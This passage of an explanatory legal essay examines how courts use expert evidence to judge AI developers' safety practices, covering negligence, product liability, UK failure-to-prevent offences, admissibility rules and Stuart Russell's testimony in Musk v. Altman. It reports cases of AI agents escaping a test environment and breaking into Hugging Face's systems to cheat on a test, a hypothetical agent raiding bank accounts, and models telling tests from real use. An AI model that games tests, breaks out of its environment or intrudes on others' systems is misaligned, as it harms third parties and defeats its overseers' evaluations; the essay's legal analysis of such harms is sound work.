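# Expert evidence and the competence of courts to judge AI safety practice

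## How a court comes to judge a developer's safety procedures

Expert evidence is opinion that a specialist gives a court on a matter the judge or jury could not work out unaided. Courts have long relied on it in cases about medicines, buildings and aircraft. They now also need it in cases about harm from artificial intelligence (AI), because deciding whether a developer took enough care requires judging testing and training methods that few lawyers or jurors have encountered. These cases usually go to a generalist court, which hears many kinds of case and whose judges and jurors need no technical training.

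The following dispute is adapted from an example in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A company releases an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A user tells the agent to make money, and it breaks into strangers' bank accounts, which neither the user nor the company intended. The account holders sue. The company produces several hundred pages of test reports and argues that it looked for this sort of behaviour before release and found very little. The account holders' expert replies that the tests were too short, that they never connected the agent to anything resembling a real bank, and that the model could probably distinguish the tests from real use.

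Similar incidents have already happened. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face did not sue, as Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. It formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, so no court examined OpenAI's precautions in a claim by Hugging Face. Settlements also tend to keep courts from judging a developer's precautions, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment.

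### What the test reports contain

A developer's safety procedures are everything it does to find and reduce the risk of harm from its system, including testing, training, monitoring and decisions about release. The reports in the bank case would mostly describe evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester writes a set of tasks, runs the model on each, often many times, and scores the results. To measure hacking ability, a tester might set up fifty deliberately vulnerable servers and count how many the model breaks into. To measure a tendency, the tester might give the model an innocent goal, make a forbidden shortcut available and record how often the model takes it. A low score may mean that the model is safe in that respect, or that the tester allowed too little time, supplied poor tools or built a setting too artificial to bring out the behaviour.

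In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, for instance by disguising a dangerous request or spreading it over a long conversation. The result is a list of the failures they found. The list proves that the model has weaknesses, but even a short list could leave many undiscovered, because the red team may have lacked time or skill.

Alignment methods are training and checking techniques meant to make a model act as its developers intend. In one common method, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The adjustment changes a vast set of numbers inside the model but produces no readable rule about bank accounts, so a court cannot learn how the developer told the agent to treat them just by reading the code.

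Many leading developers also publish safety frameworks, in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, the level at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards it promises to have in place by then. Help with making biological or chemical weapons is a typical entry. In litigation, the developer can cite its framework as evidence that it had a system for managing safety, and the claimant can hold the developer to the promises it made there.

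### Negligence and product liability

The account holders' most obvious claim is in negligence. They must show that the company failed to take the precautions a reasonable firm would take in the circumstances, and that this failure caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, US courts decide what care was reasonable by looking to earlier cases, expert opinion, relevant statutes and industry standards. A developer's failure to meet an industry standard is strong evidence for the claimant. Complying with every applicable regulation is usually necessary to show reasonable care, but it is not always sufficient.

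Following common practice does not by itself show that a developer took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US decision against the owner of a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Most tugs carried none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot defend limited testing merely by showing that its rivals test as little. The paper also argues that voluntary documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, already carry potential legal weight as evidence of reasonable practice. This argument rests on general negligence law, and courts have not yet worked out in detail what care the developer of a general-purpose model owes.

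The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the taskforce thinks a court may struggle to assess the care taken in programming software when its behaviour developed through processes opaque even to its makers. The taskforce still thinks existing principles will apply without difficulty in many cases.

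Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A claimant who alleges a design defect argues that the product is unreasonably dangerous even when made exactly as intended. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that most US courts apply some form of risk-utility test to such claims, in which the jury weighs the design's good features against its bad ones. A stricter version, which fewer courts have adopted, requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risk. In the bank case, that might be the same agent with a block on logging in to financial sites, or with a second program checking each action before it takes effect.

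Test reports also matter here, though less directly, because they show what the developer knew about the risk and which alternatives it had tried. Some courts have also recognised a duty to test adequately, and for medical products that duty continues after sale. Sharkey concludes that AI developers cannot red-team a model before release and then ignore what emerges once people start using it.

All of this depends on a court accepting that an AI model is a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and in most of it courts had ruled that it was not unless it was inside a physical object. Sharkey wants courts to stop asking whether a thing is tangible and ask instead whether it exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

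The quality of a developer's precautions would hardly matter under strict liability, because the developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed this rule for frontier AI development, on the model of liability for keeping wild animals. Evidence about safeguards would still have some relevance, because one factor in deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" is how far reasonable care can reduce its risks. However, US courts have been reluctant to add to the list of such activities.

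### Failure-to-prevent offences

Criminal law can require a court to judge a company's procedures more directly. Under section 7 of the UK *Bribery Act 2010*, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for the company. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such conduct. Once the prosecutor has established the bribe, the main issue is therefore the company's precautions.

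Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, in force since September 2025, extends the pattern to fraud, but only for large organisations. The defence is worded slightly differently, requiring the company to prove that it had such procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect, or that it was reasonable to have none. Official guidance helps with the content of those procedures but does not decide the case. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024) stresses that it is not a safe harbour, so a company can follow the guidance strictly and its defence can still fail if it ignored a risk peculiar to its own business.

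Neither offence applies to the agent in the bank case, because both require a bribe or fraud by an associated person, and an AI system is not a legal person. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) warns that a company's use of AI may still increase its exposure to the fraud offence, but that is a different problem from an agent that does harm by itself.

Slabe proposes to fill the gap with an offence modelled on section 199. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, with internal use counting as deployment. The company would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it holds the evidence, and describes the result as "a trial of the safeguards".

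No legislature appears to have enacted such an offence as of early December 2026. Australia has come closest. In November its government accepted the recommendations of a review prompted by an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a Medicare data portal. One recommendation, quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is that officials consider an offence for cases where an AI model does harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps" to stop it. That wording leaves open who must prove whether the developer took reasonable steps. In the Taiwanese news report *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*, 葉 (2026) takes the proposal to mean that the company must prove its precautions, as in Britain. But the recommendation makes the failure part of the offence itself, and prosecutors normally have to prove every part of an offence.

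Australian academics have welcomed the idea with reservations. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University expects problems in proving fault and foreseeability, while Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be more useful. In April 2026, British MPs rejected a narrower proposal, which would have criminalised the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

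### Who decides, and who must prove what

Who decides depends on the country and the type of case. In a US negligence trial, the jury normally decides whether the developer took enough care. The judge controls what the jury hears, and in federal courts this includes checking that expert opinion is relevant and reliable (the Daubert test). In England, a judge sitting alone decides almost all negligence claims and gives reasons, while serious criminal charges go to a jury, which doesn't give reasons.

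Civil claimants must prove that their case is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in the US, the preponderance of the evidence. Prosecutors must meet the much higher criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A company that relies on a procedures defence has to meet only the civil standard.

| Route | Who usually decides | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | What the company must prove |
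|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Jury in the US, judge in England | Lack of reasonable care that caused foreseeable harm, as more likely than not | Nothing on reasonable care |
| Design defect (US) | Jury | A defective design that caused the harm, as more likely than not | In most states, nothing on the defect |
| Failure to prevent bribery or fraud (England) | Jury | The bribery or fraud and its link to the company, beyond reasonable doubt | Adequate or reasonable procedures, as more likely than not |

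The burden of proof matters most when the technical evidence is inconclusive. If a jury hears the experts and thinks the testing is as likely to have been good enough as not, a claimant suing for negligence loses. A company relying on a procedures defence also loses on the same evidence, because the company has to prove that its testing was good enough.

### R v Skansen Interiors

Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment contractor with about 30 staff, was the first company to put the adequate-procedures defence to a jury. Its managing director had paid £10,000 to a project manager at another firm to secure two contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the arrangement in 2014, stopped a further payment of £29,000 and reported the matter to the authorities, who charged the company anyway. After a two-day trial at Southwark Crown Court, the jury convicted it on 21 February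 2018.

Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson list the evidence on adequacy in *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*. They worked for the firm that defended Skansen, so their account of the defence is close to first-hand. The company relied on its small size, as everyone worked in one open-plan room that was smaller than the courtroom. It had general policies on honest dealing, one of them on a laminated card on the office wall. Several people had to approve each invoice, and the contracts prohibited bribery. A junior finance clerk testified that the company had an ethos of honesty and integrity. Skansen also argued that stopping the last and largest payment showed that its controls worked.

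The prosecutor replied that Skansen had few records of any effort to build a culture of compliance, no evidence that staff had read the policies, and nobody with explicit responsibility for preventing bribery. It had also not reacted when the Bribery Act came in. The new chief executive, by contrast, had emailed all staff a specific policy and made them click a button to confirm their agreement.

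Neither Qureshi and colleagues nor Addleshaw Goddard's *R v Skansen Interiors Limited* mentions an expert witness. Jurors could judge a laminated card and an invoice system from ordinary experience, but they could not judge an evaluation of an AI agent that way. Still, a prosecutor could make much of the same case against an AI developer without an expert. A jury can understand that nobody read the red team's report, or that the company released a new model based on tests of the old one.

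The case offers little other guidance. The judge gave no view on what adequate procedures would have been, and the sentence was an absolute discharge because the company was dormant and had no assets. The lawyers Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that it is a precedent for anything. Addleshaw Goddard note that a company needs this defence only after its procedures have failed at least once, and must then persuade a jury that they were nonetheless good enough, a lesson that applies well beyond bribery.

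### Three questions inside one

When a court asks whether a developer's safety procedures were reasonable, an expert may testify that "the testing was inadequate." That testimony combines separate judgments about what happened technically, what precautions were available, and whether it was reasonable to leave them out.

What happened is a question of fact, though often a hard one to answer. In the bank case, somebody has to go through the agent's logs, rerun the model under similar conditions and find out whether the break-ins came from its training, the user's instructions or a fault in software that another firm had added. Such an investigation can be very large. After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found that some 700 agents had taken part. No judge or juror could reconstruct such an event without specialists.

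Courts need specialists almost as much to establish what the developer could have done. Specialists can say whether a longer evaluation would probably have revealed the behaviour, whether a method of blocking it existed at the time of release, what the method would have cost and how much useful work it would have prevented. Some of these answers are estimates on which competent experts will differ, but their training gives them an advantage in making them.

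That advantage mostly ends at the question of whether the omission was reasonable. An expert can report that few developers ran a particular check, or that it would have delayed release by a month. Whether a company may risk strangers' savings to avoid that delay is a judgment about how much danger people may impose on one another, and the law leaves it to the judge or jury. The two kinds of question overlap somewhat, since calling an alternative design "reasonable" already involves some weighing of cost against safety. Even so, two experts who disagree about whether testing was "adequate" may agree entirely on what the agent did and on what another month of testing would have found. They then disagree about how much caution the company owed the account holders, which a juror can judge without training in machine learning.

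## Which experts a court may hear

An ordinary witness tells a court what they saw, heard or did. An engineer who worked on the agent in the bank case could describe the tests the company ran and the warnings colleagues raised. The account holders would need an expert to establish whether longer testing would have revealed the break-ins. Before the court could hear the expert's opinion, the judge would have to rule it admissible. How far to believe the opinion is a separate question, called weight, which jurors decide in a jury trial.

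In a US federal civil case, each side normally hires its own experts, known as party experts. Before trial, the expert hands over a written report listing every opinion, the facts and data behind each one, recent publications and the expert's fee. The other side's lawyers question the expert under oath and can then ask the judge to exclude some or all of the opinions. Excluding the opinions of a claimant's expert can end the case, because a claimant who needs an expert to prove what went wrong then has little evidence left to put before a jury.

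### From Frye to Kumho Tire

At James Frye's murder trial, his lawyers wanted to call a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and was ready to testify that he had told the truth. The trial judge refused to hear this, and in 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal because the technique had not yet won general acceptance among specialists in its field. Under the *Frye* test, a judge must find out whether the relevant specialists accept a method, but need not decide whether they are right. A sound new method is therefore excluded until they generally accept it. The judge must also choose which field is relevant, and that choice can decide the outcome, since lie-detector examiners, for example, accept lie detectors. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania still use versions of the test.

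The US Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test in the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, which the mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering some 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts refused to hear them, partly because the new analysis was unpublished and other scientists had not reviewed it.

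The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could no longer be the whole test. It suggested five factors for the judge to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it, usually through publication;
- how often it gives a wrong answer, a figure that few AI evaluations come with;
- whether standards exist for carrying it out;
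- whether it has gained general acceptance.

The list is flexible, and an opinion can pass without satisfying every item. The judge should look at the expert's methods and leave the conclusions to the jury, which can rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak evidence. When the case went back to the appeals court, the court applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again in 1995. It gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently or for the lawsuit.

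*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) blurred the line between methods and conclusions. Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs in the transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and need not accept a link that rests only on the expert's word. The same objection could apply to an expert who draws a confident opinion about an agent's behaviour with real banks from its failures in a laboratory test. The Court also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on these rulings, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about similar experts and an appeals court may uphold both.

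It remained unclear whether any of this applied to practical expertise. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a tyre that blew out on a family's minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert, a tyre failure analyst, examined the tyre by eye and touch for four signs that the owner had driven on it underinflated or overloaded. His rule was to blame a defect if he found fewer than two. He found some of the signs but dismissed them as too slight. The Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of engineers and other practitioners as well as scientists, using the *Daubert* factors where useful. Practitioners must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as they would to their ordinary work. The Court upheld the exclusion of the analyst's testimony. A red-teamer who testifies that a developer stopped looking too early also relies largely on skill and experience,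 and would face this version of the test.

### Rule 702 since December 2023

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now codifies the Daubert test. A witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The rule requires no degree or licence, which matters for AI safety because the field has no licences and few dedicated degrees. The party offering the witness must then satisfy the judge that the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, that the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, and that it comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case.

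Since 1 December 2023 the rule has also stated that the party must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets each requirement. Little of the wording changed, as Trial Magazine (2025) notes. The drafters were trying to stop courts from treating the requirements as questions of weight. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules, explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been doing so.

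The difference can decide what a jury hears. Suppose the account holders' expert had seen only a tenth of the agent's logs. A judge who treats this as a matter of weight lets the expert testify and leaves the company's lawyers to point out the gap. Under the amended rule, the judge must first decide whether a tenth was enough, and must exclude the opinion if the arguments on that are evenly balanced.

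Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* describes a second change. The rule used to require that the expert had "reliably applied" sound methods, but now the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application of them. A judge can therefore exclude an opinion that goes further than the expert's results support, such as testimony about all versions of a model from an analyst who ran a good test on only one.

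Rule 702 contains no standards for particular disciplines. Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, once asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse for a long official note on forensic evidence. The insider who recounts this in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* replied that notes may only explain real changes to the text. For help with a discipline, judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published by the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies. Its fourth edition appeared on 31 December 2025 and, according to the law firm Dechert, has new chapters on computer science and artificial intelligence.

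Federal rules allow an expert to give an opinion on the issue the jury must decide, but judges generally exclude bare legal conclusions. An expert in the bank case therefore could not testify that the company was negligent.

Proposed Rule 707 deals with a different problem, AI output that a party offers as evidence without an expert to explain it. The rule is still a draft. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026, rewrote it and, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), planned a mini-conference on it for the autumn.

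### California's Sargon test

Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, where state courts follow *Sargon v. Univ. Southern Cal* (2012) rather than Rule 702. In that case, a small dental implant company sued a university, alleging that it had broken a contract to run clinical tests on the company's new implant. The company had earned $101,000 in net profit in 1998, but it claimed between $200 million and more than $1 billion in lost profits, on the theory that it would have become a world leader. Its expert's figures depended on how innovative the jury thought the company was compared with the largest manufacturers. The trial judge excluded the figures, and the California Supreme Court agreed.

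Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast November 26, 2012* (2012) sets out the court's grounds for exclusion. A California judge must exclude an opinion that rests on material an expert may not reasonably rely on, on reasons that the material does not support, or on speculation. The second ground closely resembles *Joiner*, which the court cited along with *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire*. Appellate Strategist's *California Supreme Court Trial Courts Must Act as Gatekeepers* (2012) suggested that state and federal practice might differ less than most lawyers had thought.

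Unlike federal courts, California courts still apply a general acceptance test, descended from *Frye*, to new scientific techniques. A developer could argue that a novel AI evaluation is such a technique and that specialists have not yet accepted it, whereas a federal judge could admit the same evaluation on other grounds. Most disputes would probably be decided under *Sargon* instead, which a California judge has already applied to experts in the social media litigation.

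### The English rules

The first test in English law is whether the court needs an expert. In *R v Turner* (1975), a man who had killed his girlfriend with a hammer claimed that she had provoked him by telling him about other men. His lawyers wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he was not mentally ill but that his personality made his account of his reaction believable. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should not hear this, because an expert is unnecessary where jurors can "form their own conclusions without help". By that rule, an English jury would need an expert to judge whether a red team's methods could have found a fault, but not to judge whether anyone should have read the team's report.

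In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish appeal that English courts also follow, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a court could hear an expert on safety precautions. Tracey Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, slipped on an icy path while walking to a client. Her expert, a health and safety engineer, testified about how employers assess such risks and about inexpensive grips that fit over ordinary shoes. The Scottish appeal judges thought the court didn't need this help, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It said courts should consider whether the evidence will assist them, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports the opinion. The engineer could explain the risks and the available precautions, but the judge had to decide whether the employer had broken the law. An AI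 safety expert would have much the same role, but without the decades of published guidance that health and safety engineers have on ice and footwear.

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, no party in a civil case may call an expert without the court's permission, and the judge should allow only expert evidence that is "reasonably required to resolve the proceedings". A party who asks for permission must identify the expert's field and the issues the evidence will address, and estimate the cost. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the client who pays. Where specialists disagree, the expert must summarise the range of opinion in the report and give reasons for their own view. US federal rules impose no such overriding duty on experts called by a party, although those experts do testify under oath.

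Part 35 has no reliability threshold like the one in Rule 702. A judge sitting alone controls the evidence and decides the case, so the judge often admits a weak opinion and then explains why it deserves little weight.

The stakes are different in criminal trials, where a jury gives no reasons for its verdict. At Sally Clark's trial in 1999 for the murder of her two baby sons, Roy Meadow, a paediatrician and not a statistician, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for one such death, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent. They may not be, since siblings share genes and a home. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because another expert had failed to disclose medical test results.

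After this and other troubling cases, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examined expert evidence in criminal trials. It concluded in 2011 that judges were admitting such evidence too readily and with too little scrutiny. It drafted a bill that would allow criminal courts to admit an expert's opinion only if the opinion was sufficiently reliable, and that listed factors to guide the judge. In November 2013 the government declined to legislate because it could not be sure that the savings from fewer bad prosecutions and appeals would cover the cost of extra hearings before trial.

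The government instead invited the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to act, and much of the proposal entered English practice that way in 2014. Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires an expert to give the court an objective and unbiased opinion, along with the information the court needs to judge whether that opinion is reliable enough to admit. The accompanying practice direction lists factors for judging reliability, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty in any test, whether other specialists have reviewed the material, whether the expert has gone outside their field, and whether the expert followed established practice or explained a departure from it. It also warns against opinions that rest on an untested hypothesis or an unjustified assumption.

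These factors overlap heavily with *Daubert*, but the judge's power to exclude still comes from case law, not an Act of Parliament. The factors would apply if Britain created the failure-to-prevent offence that Slabe proposes and a developer called an expert to defend its precautions.

### Stuart Russell in Musk v. Altman

Few judges have applied any of these rules to an expert on AI safety. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge, did so in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and had given it $38 million in its early years. He sued OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for abandoning its charitable mission in pursuit of profit, and Microsoft for helping them. He hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook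 on AI, to explain why the mission mattered.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell altogether. Its lawyers accepted his academic credentials at a hearing on 13 March but argued that his opinions had too little scientific support and were only his personal views, Local News Matters reported. Gonzalez Rogers ruled on each of Russell's four opinions separately in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

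| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without investment and a better understanding of how AI works and how to control it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all tasks, despite the safety risks | Admitted |
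| If people do not deal with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

The judge readily accepted Russell's qualifications, since he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. On relevance, OpenAI mainly argued that he had offered no opinion on its specific safety practices. The judge replied that his opinions could still help the jury decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments. Musk claimed that OpenAI had promised to develop a dangerous technology for the public's benefit, so evidence that the technology was powerful and risky was directly relevant to his claim.

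OpenAI separately attacked the opinion on incentives, arguing that it rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The same objection succeeded in *Joiner*, but the judge rejected it here because Russell had long experience in the field, had worked on AI safety policy and had cited evidence of massive private investment. The ruling is open to some doubt, since the incentives of companies and governments are more a matter of economics and politics than of computer science. The judge did not go through the *Daubert* factors for any of the opinions, which *Kumho Tire* allows when an expert relies on experience.

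The judge excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe for two reasons. Russell had cited estimates of the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction. At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which would compound to between about 10 and 26 percent over the decade. Musk's side told the court that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own. They were therefore hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered to prove what they assert, and an expert may not simply repeat hearsay to the jury. The judge also found that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of such unsupported figures as evidence. OpenAI had argued that jurors might start worrying about their own families.

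Federal rules let experts rely on other people's data, even when it would itself be inadmissible, if specialists in the field reasonably rely on such data. But the expert has to analyse the data and form their own opinion, which Russell had not done with the probabilities.

### What the jury heard about safety

The order left some doubt about how much the judge had excluded. She had found unfair prejudice only "to the extent" that the opinion relied on the unsupported probabilities, but she granted OpenAI's motion against the whole opinion. On 30 April Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, brought a slide to court that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe, and he argued that the judge had barred only numbers. According to Piedmont Exedra, she replied that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

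Molo protested that everyone could die because of AI. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that there were risks, pointed out that Musk was building the same technology, and told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI safety. She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial on that subject. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) also reports this last remark.

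Russell testified in early May for $5,000 an hour. As Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, he told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also warned that the first company to develop AGI would gain a large and growing lead.

The jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk, who testified that AI "could also kill everyone" when he explained why he had founded OpenAI. A witness may describe the fears that led him to act, and the judge does not have to check whether those fears rest on reliable methods. The rules kept the computer scientist from discussing extinction but allowed Musk, a party to the case, to raise it as evidence only of his own motives.

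Evidence about OpenAI's conduct came from people who were not testifying as AI experts. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the jury that OpenAI had dissolved her team, which worked on preparing for AGI, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

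OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge because his subject was the duties of a board. That is a fair answer when a review was skipped, since a court can judge the omission as a failure of management. It would not help when a review took place but used poor tests.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but the judge accepted it. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so nobody knows what the jurors thought of Russell's evidence. Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026).

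### If safety practice were the issue

Other judges do not have to follow the order, but lawyers will probably cite it when they want to call an AI safety researcher. It offers good support for the researcher's qualifications and for general testimony about risk, but much less for an opinion that a particular developer tested too little, because Russell gave no such opinion for the judge to examine.

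In the bank case, general testimony that AI can malfunction would hardly help the jury, since the company need not dispute it. The account holders would want an expert to testify that this agent's tests were too short and that another month of testing would probably have exposed the break-ins. The judge would have to ask how much of the test data the expert had seen, how the expert had concluded "probably", and whether anyone had checked that method. The expert might not be able to answer those questions from experience alone, even with fifty years of it.

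A court in another case might also decide not to exclude evidence about catastrophic risk. If claimants alleged that a developer had ignored a danger of mass harm, evidence about that danger would be central to the case and harder for a judge to dismiss as a distraction. An expert would still need a defensible estimate of their own or would have to testify without numbers.

Another part of the order is encouraging for experts in a young field. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. He based this on Musk's share of the early funding, an ownership split the founders discussed in 2017, Musk's stake in his own AI company, and his nonfinancial help. OpenAI and Microsoft objected that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. The judge admitted the estimate because valuing such a start-up was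 unusual and the facts were relatively new. She treated the complaint about convenient factors as a matter of weight for the jury, relying on appeals decisions from before the 2023 amendment. A stricter judge could see that complaint as a question the amendment tells courts to settle before the jury hears the expert.

The order could cause more trouble for developers that rely on outside reviews. OpenAI wanted to tell the jury that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had investigated its restructuring and had not objected. The judge allowed witnesses to say that discussions took place but not how they ended, because nobody from either office would be in court to answer questions. She also barred OpenAI's witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had independently investigated Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, because that would have required a trial within the trial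 about the investigation. She applied the same approach against Musk, excluding a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he left as hearsay with no other relevant use.

A developer that had paid an outside firm to test its agent would face a similar difficulty if it offered the firm's favourable report as proof that the agent was safe. It could usually still offer the report to show what it knew when it released the agent. In civil cases, a court might admit a government body's findings without testimony from their author, because federal rules make an exception for factual findings from an official investigation unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. With a private review, the developer would be safest calling the person who ran the tests to testify. That person would have to qualify as an expert and answer the other side's questions.

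## The view that ordinary trials with party experts are enough

An outside tester whose testimony the judge admits still has to persuade the jury, usually against an expert hired by the other side. One view is that courts need nothing more than this contest to decide AI negligence cases. Each side's lawyers attack the other side's evidence, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer was careful enough. Courts have settled disputes about medicines, aircraft and industrial chemicals this way for decades, although few jurors understood pharmacology or aerodynamics.

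The writers with the best arguments for this view make a weaker claim. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a "qualified defense" of negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, but he also thinks new regulation is urgent. Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, and they accept that judges and jurors arguably lack the expertise to assess a developer's care. They argue that developers already owe a general duty of care, and that courts can use expert testimony and industry standards to enforce it while legislators decide what else to do.

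### Why a general duty suits a general technology

Most legal scholars who write about AI prefer an alternative to negligence, such as strict liability or product liability. Ramakrishnan objects that those rules depend on assumptions that don't hold for foundation models. Product liability, for instance, developed to cover goods that a company sells. A foundation model can do harm before anyone has bought it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. It can also do harm after thieves copy it or the developer gives it away. Negligence law covers all of these cases, because its duty to take reasonable care applies to any activity that foreseeably endangers other people.

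Negligence also lets a court count benefits that the developer does not collect. A model that finds security flaws may protect thousands of companies that never pay for it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, so it might withhold a model that was worth releasing. A jury in a negligence case can count the lost protection as a harm of delaying release, although the experts can then dispute the size of that loss too.

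The general duty might not cover the bank case. US negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and the account holders lost money without suffering any injury or physical damage. A judge might therefore dismiss their claim before any expert testified. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as breaking into bank accounts.

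### What courts did with earlier technologies

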